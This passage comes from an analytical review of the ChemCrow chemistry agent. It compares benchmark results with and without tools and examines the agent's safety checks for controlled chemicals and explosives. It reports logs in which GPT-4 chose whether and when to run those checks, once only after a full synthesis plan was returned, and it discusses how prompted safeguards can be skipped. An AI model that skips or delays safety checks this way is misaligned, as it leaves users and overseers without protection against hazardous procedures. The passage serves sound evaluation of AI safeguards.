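| IUPAC name to SMILES | 50 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| Predict drug side effects | 50 | 44 | 36 | 62 | 32 |
| MMLU chemistry | 70 | 80.5 | 43.3 | 76.7 | 68.6 |
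| SciBench chemistry | 223 | 60.7 | 52.5 | 60.7 | 56.1 |
| GPQA chemistry | 93 | 40.5 | 27.5 | 52.3 | 35.2 |

ChemCrow helped most when it had a tool for the exact task. It raised GPT-4o's correct reaction predictions from 6 out of 50 to 36, far too large a difference to be chance. Some other differences are small enough to be noise, such as the drop from 22 correct answers to 18 on side effects. But ChemCrow with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on five of the six tasks about predicting a molecule's properties, for which ChemCrow has no dedicated tools.

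On the exams, ChemCrow did worse than the model alone in every comparison. With GPT-4o, its score on GPQA was close to the 25% that guessing among four options would give. The MMLU drop is somewhat exaggerated because Yu and colleagues removed questions that every model had answered correctly in preliminary runs. Putting them back would shrink the gap in percentage points but not reverse it.

#### Which ChemCrow did they test?

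Yu and colleagues describe ChemCrow as having 18 tools but do not say which release they ran. They probably used the open-source release, which had 12 of the tools according to Bran and colleagues, because the full system was never public.

The name-conversion result also suggests that the tools differed from the original ones. ChemCrow with GPT-4o produced a valid SMILES string for only 18% of the names, compared with 66% for GPT-4o alone. The original Name2SMILES could fall back on OPSIN for systematic names, so it should have done much better.

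Yu and colleagues report that several ChemCrow tools no longer worked properly. They mention an error in the reaction predictor, although the 72% score means it must have worked for most questions in that test. The results are best read as a measure of ChemCrow as an outside group could run it in 2024, and are weaker evidence about the system in the published paper.

#### Why did tools make the exam results worse?

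Yu and colleagues base their explanation on their own agent, ChemToolAgent, which builds on ChemCrow and has 29 tools. It did better than ChemCrow on the exams, but with GPT-4o it scored 71.0% on MMLU and 33.8% on GPQA, still below GPT-4o alone.

A chemist and two doctoral students reviewed the failures of ChemToolAgent with GPT-4o. On the specialised tasks, tools caused more than 99% of 102 errors, mostly through wrong predictions. On MMLU, more than 90% of 64 errors were reasoning errors.

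One of these questions asks what remains after one gram of rubidium reacts with one gram of bromine. The Python tool correctly gave 0.0117 moles of rubidium and 0.0063 moles of bromine. GPT-4o then worked out that this much rubidium needs only 0.00585 moles of bromine, which means the rubidium would run out first. It nevertheless concluded that the bromine would run out and chose the wrong answer, a mistake that a better calculator would not have prevented.

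Yu and colleagues suggest two causes. An agent has to understand the question, choose tools and interpret their output at once, which may distract the model from the problem. Tool outputs can also be wrong or conflict with the model's knowledge. Both are plausible, but the researchers did not test them separately.

Another experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that the prompt was part of the problem. When they added five worked examples, ChemToolAgent with Claude rose from 70.0% to 82.9% on MMLU and moved ahead of Claude without tools, which scored 78.6% with five examples. With GPT-4o the agent also improved, to 75.7%, but stayed behind the model alone at 79.0%. Claude with tools also beat Claude alone on SciBench, 65.9% to 60.7%, which the researchers attribute largely to its frequent use of Python for calculations.

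None of this fully explains ChemCrow's results. On the high-school chemistry questions in MMLU, ChemCrow with GPT-4o scored 47.6%, while GPT-4o alone scored 88.6%. The drop was far smaller when ChemCrow used Claude. It seems unlikely that access to tools reduced GPT-4o's knowledge of chemistry that much. Formatting failures like those in ChemCrow's own logs may account for many of the lost answers, but Yu and colleagues did not publish an error analysis for ChemCrow that could confirm this.

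### Does the gap persist in newer models?

The gap on specialised tasks remained in 2024. GPT-4o, released a year after GPT-4, could not convert any of the 50 IUPAC names into the right SMILES string. Bran and colleagues had attributed this kind of failure to the basic design of language models.

A smaller model in the same study is evidence against that view. LlaSMol has about seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and its developers had trained it on SMolInstruct's training questions. Without any tools, it converted 60% of the names correctly, found 96% of the molecular formulas and predicted 56% of the reaction products. It also found the right starting materials for 26% of products, more than ChemCrow did with either model. A language model can therefore learn much of what GPT-4 lacked, so GPT-4's weakness was at least partly due to its training.

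The December 2025 results for Molecules, ChemCrow's successor, do not establish how much tools add now, because Molecules and ether0, the model it beat, differ in more than their tools. Measuring that would require running the same current model on the same questions with and without tools. General-purpose models have improved greatly since 2024, so GPT-4o's 12% on reaction prediction does not show how well current models perform without tools.

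The gap is likely to narrow most for skills that a model can learn, such as reading SMILES or predicting common reactions. It should last longer for tasks that depend on information from outside the model. Even a model that is very good at chemistry needs a catalogue to find a reagent's current price and an instrument to identify what is in a flask.

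## Safety checks and the authors' changing account of misuse

A chemistry assistant can contribute to harm through accidents, when someone without proper training follows a bad or hazardous procedure, or through misuse, when someone uses it to help them cause harm deliberately. A precaution against one may not work against the other. A warning, for example, helps a careless user but won't stop a malicious one. A refusal stops both, but it also blocks people who have a good reason to ask.

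### The three safety tools

ControlledChemicalCheck compares a molecule with international lists of chemical weapons and the substances used to make them. The lists come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, and from the Australia Group, in which governments coordinate export controls. If the molecule is on a list, the agent should stop at once. If it is not, the tool measures how closely the molecule resembles the listed ones and gives a warning if the similarity exceeds a set threshold.

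ExplosiveCheck looks in PubChem for an "Explosive" rating under the Globally Harmonized System, an international scheme for classifying and labelling chemical hazards.

SafetySummary collects PubChem's data on a molecule and has a language model summarise it under four headings: danger to the person handling the molecule, general hazard information, environmental risks, and whether the molecule is a controlled chemical. Where PubChem has no information, GPT-4 may fill the gap as long as it says so. This makes the summary more complete but mixes guesses with recorded data. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *LabSafety Bench*, warn that an "illusion of understanding" may lead researchers to overestimate how reliable language models are. A note that GPT-4 supplied part of a summary only helps users who read it and trust that part less.

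### Checks in code and checks in a prompt

A program can enforce a safety check in code. For example, the planning tool could run the check itself and refuse to return a plan if it flags a problem, so the language model could not skip the check. Developers can instead request the check in the prompt, with an instruction such as "check the safety information before you continue". The model will usually comply, but it may omit the check, run it too late or misread the result.

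Bran and colleagues say that ChemCrow combines both kinds. In the published paper, they say the checks for controlled chemicals and explosives run automatically when a user requests a synthesis. The supplement has a diagram of the safety workflow, and according to its caption, the agent follows these steps for every prompt.

The logs are not clear evidence of this. In one log, released by ur-whitelab, the user asks ChemCrow to plan the synthesis of a well-known explosive. GPT-4 looks up the structure, then writes that it needs to check whether the compound is an explosive or a chemical weapon. It calls ExplosiveCheck, which returns "Molecule is explosive" after a retry with the right kind of identifier. GPT-4 then tells the user that it cannot provide a plan because the compound is explosive, and never calls the planner.

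The outcome was what the developers wanted, but GPT-4 made the two important decisions, to run the check and to refuse when it saw the result. The tool only reported a fact, and the log has no record of the surrounding program ending the run. GPT-4 also mentioned chemical weapons in its reasoning without calling the tool that checks for them.

It is hard to tell how much ExplosiveCheck contributed, because the compound is so well known that GPT-4 might have refused without any tools, and the notebook does not include a run of plain GPT-4 on the same request. A less familiar explosive would have tested the tool better. The refusal also had nothing to do with the user's purpose. The compound is also a medicine, and a check on the molecule alone cannot distinguish a pharmacist from anyone else.

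The two robotic logs are less reassuring. In the DEET run, GPT-4 called ExplosiveCheck only after the planner had returned a full procedure, though before the robot started. The Takemoto log shows no safety tool. ReactionExecute printed many of its internal steps, such as selecting a route and correcting the procedure, but no safety check, though one may have run without printing anything. Every safety check visible in these three logs was one that GPT-4 decided to make.

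### What "not known to be explosive" means

In the DEET run, GPT-4 submitted the product and both starting materials to ExplosiveCheck in a single query. The tool returned "Molecule not known to be explosive", and GPT-4 reported to the user that none of the three was known to be explosive. The tool's output does not show that it had found a record for any of them.

A user would see the same words whether PubChem had a thorough hazard record that did not classify the molecule as explosive or had no hazard record at all. In the second case, the check has provided no information about the molecule. It would be safer for the tool to give a separate answer, such as "no record found", and for the program to then stop and ask a chemist.

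This problem is greatest for new molecules, which ChemCrow is supposed to help chemists find. In the chromophore experiment, the researchers discarded every candidate that appeared in PubChem, so a PubChem search could not have identified a hazard in any of the 35 that remained. The similarity comparison in ControlledChemicalCheck partly fills this gap for controlled chemicals. But it measures shared structural fragments, not hazard, so it will also flag harmless molecules.

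Even when a record exists, it can be incomplete. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, an explosion at a chemical plant in Belle, West Virginia, killed one person and seriously injured two in December 2020. US investigators cited a safety data sheet, the standard document on a chemical's hazards, as a contributing cause because it left out some known hazards.

AIChE also notes that explosive material can form through evaporation or side reactions, and that many common solvents slowly form explosive compounds. ChemCrow's safety tools check individual molecules, so they would probably miss dangers from a bottle's age, a reaction's scale or how a chemist heats it. Bran and colleagues suggest that the correction loop also helps by adapting procedures to the robot, "alleviating lab safety concerns", but a procedure that the robot can carry out may still be dangerous.

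### How the account of misuse changed

In the abstract of the first preprint, Bran, Cox, White and Schwaller wrote that tools like ChemCrow carry a "significant risk of misuse". The preprint also had a section on dual use. An expanded preprint from mid-2023, which already included the robot and all 18 tools, kept the warning and the section.

In that version, Bran and colleagues argued that the safeguards developers build into language models become fragile once the models have tools. They wrote that people could direct ChemCrow towards malicious objectives "with relative ease", and they called additional protective measures essential. They also cited a 2023 paper White wrote with Campbell and Herington on censoring chemical data to reduce dual-use risk.

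The October 2023 preprint no longer had the dual-use section. The published paper instead has a section called "Unintended risks", which covers laboratory accidents, mistakes in the model's reasoning and intellectual property. The table compares the mid-2023 preprint with the published paper.

| | Preprint, mid-2023 | Published paper, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in the abstract | "significant risk of misuse" | Not mentioned |
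| Section on dual use | Yes | No |
| Further protective measures | Essential | "not currently essential" |
| Safety guidelines | Hard-coded | Hard-coded and prompted |
| Stated purpose of the guidelines | "to diminish potential misuse" | "to ensure safety" |
| Controlled-chemical check | Listed molecules | Listed molecules, plus a warning for similar ones |
| Warning in the introduction about risks to non-experts | Yes | No |

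Some of these changes made the paper more precise. "Hard-coded and prompted" fits the logs better than "hard-coded" alone, since GPT-4 called the safety tools itself. The similarity warning also adds a safeguard. But the list of tools did not get shorter, so removing a risky tool cannot explain the paper's lower estimate of the need for protection.

Bran and colleagues do not say why they removed the section on dual use. They kept a tool that screens for chemical weapons, which they describe as a way to reduce "unintended risks". A rule that stops the agent whenever a chemical weapon comes up is at least as relevant to misuse as to accidents, though a user could request a listed chemical without knowing what it was. The published system therefore still has a defence against misuse, even though the paper no longer discusses that risk under its own heading.

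The notice on the reduced public package also changed. In an early version, Bran and colleagues attributed the missing tools to "API usage restrictions and dual-use concern". An API is the interface through which one program calls another, and its provider can limit who uses it and for what. In a later version, Bran and colleagues mention only the API restrictions. They do not explain why they dropped the other reason, and they do not specify in either version which reason applied to which tool.

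In the acknowledgements of the mid-2023 preprint, Bran and colleagues thank IBM's team for limited access to the RoboRXN robot platform, which IBM had granted only for the syntheses in the paper. This restriction alone would have prevented them from offering the public a working connection to the robot, even if they had had no concerns about misuse.

### Does combining the tools add risk?

Bran and colleagues justify the lighter approach in a single sentence of the published paper, which says that ChemCrow's risks are similar to those of using "the individual open-source tools". Written out in steps, the argument is roughly:

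1. The tools are already available to people who want them.
2. ChemCrow only combines these tools.
3. Combining them adds little risk.
4. Extensive protective measures are therefore "not currently essential".

They add that developers should consider such measures if new tools bring notable new risks.

The first step is only partly true. RDKit and paper-qa are open source, but the paper describes RoboRXN and the reaction-naming software as proprietary. This does not seriously weaken the argument, because the restrictions on those tools still apply when ChemCrow calls them. A better first step would be that ChemCrow gives nobody access to a tool they could not otherwise use.

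The third step is much harder to defend, because Bran and colleagues present the combination as valuable in the same paper. They write in the abstract that ChemCrow "lowers barriers for non-experts" and that "new capabilities emerge" when GPT-4 has the tools. One barrier is the computing skill needed to use the separate programs together. If combining the tools removes this barrier for well-intentioned users, it should also remove it for some malicious ones.

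The paper's concession that a person could get the same results by using the tools individually does not resolve this. It applies to someone who has access to the tools and knows how to operate them, and it may not be true for a non-expert.

The published conclusion would be compatible with the claim about lower barriers if ChemCrow helped legitimate users a lot and malicious ones very little. A chemist in a well-equipped laboratory may lack only computing skills, so removing that obstacle is enough. Someone planning harm would face other obstacles, such as getting and handling materials, which a text-based assistant does not remove. Bran and colleagues do not make this argument, and it would need evidence about which obstacles matter most in practice.

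Operators and chemists also review what happens on a robotic platform, which is a useful defence against misuse because the reviewer is someone other than the user. This review does not cover written plans, however, and most of ChemCrow's demonstrations ended with a written answer. The user's approval before a robotic run can prevent an accident if the user knows enough to notice a problem, but it offers no protection against a user who wants to do harm. The reduced public release does not give users access to the robot, but it still lets them add their own tools, and they would have to assess any new risks from those tools themselves.

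Ryan Stendall, an outside chemist and AI safety researcher, has questioned the focus on whether tools are available. In Bajema's (2024) *Author Interview*, a recording from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, Stendall argues that models like ChatGPT could lower the barriers to developing and using chemical weapons. Stendall also co-wrote an article on how language models might help people become competent enough to carry out an attack.

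If a lack of competence holds most people back, an assistant could add risk just by making existing tools easier to use. Stendall's concern is about language models in general, so it does not show how much ChemCrow would help. In Yu and colleagues' tests, ChemCrow was much better than the model alone at some specialised tasks but worse on chemistry exams, which suggests any help would have been uneven.

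Concern about misuse also reached the US government, according to the show notes for a January 2026 interview with White on the podcast Latent Space. The notes say that ChemCrow set off "a storm of anxiety" about AI and weapons, that Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, presented the paper to the president, and that intelligence or security agencies held meetings about it. The notes are a loose summary. They date the release to March 2023, a month too early, and describe laboratory automation as part of it, though the first preprint had no robotic syntheses.

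According to a summary of another podcast, Live Forever Club's *Building an AI Scientist*, White expects AI systems to become scientific collaborators that could speed up discovery, provided humans stay "ethically and intellectually in control". This condition is about AI in general, not the particular risks of ChemCrow.

The debate over whether combining the tools adds risk lacks a direct measurement of how much ChemCrow helps non-experts. Expert chemists graded its answers, and the paper reports no trial with beginners. A study could give one group of beginners the separate tools and another group ChemCrow, then have both plan syntheses of harmless compounds. If the ChemCrow group did much better, it would be hard to argue that combining the tools adds little risk, but if it did no better, the claim that ChemCrow lowers barriers would be doubtful.
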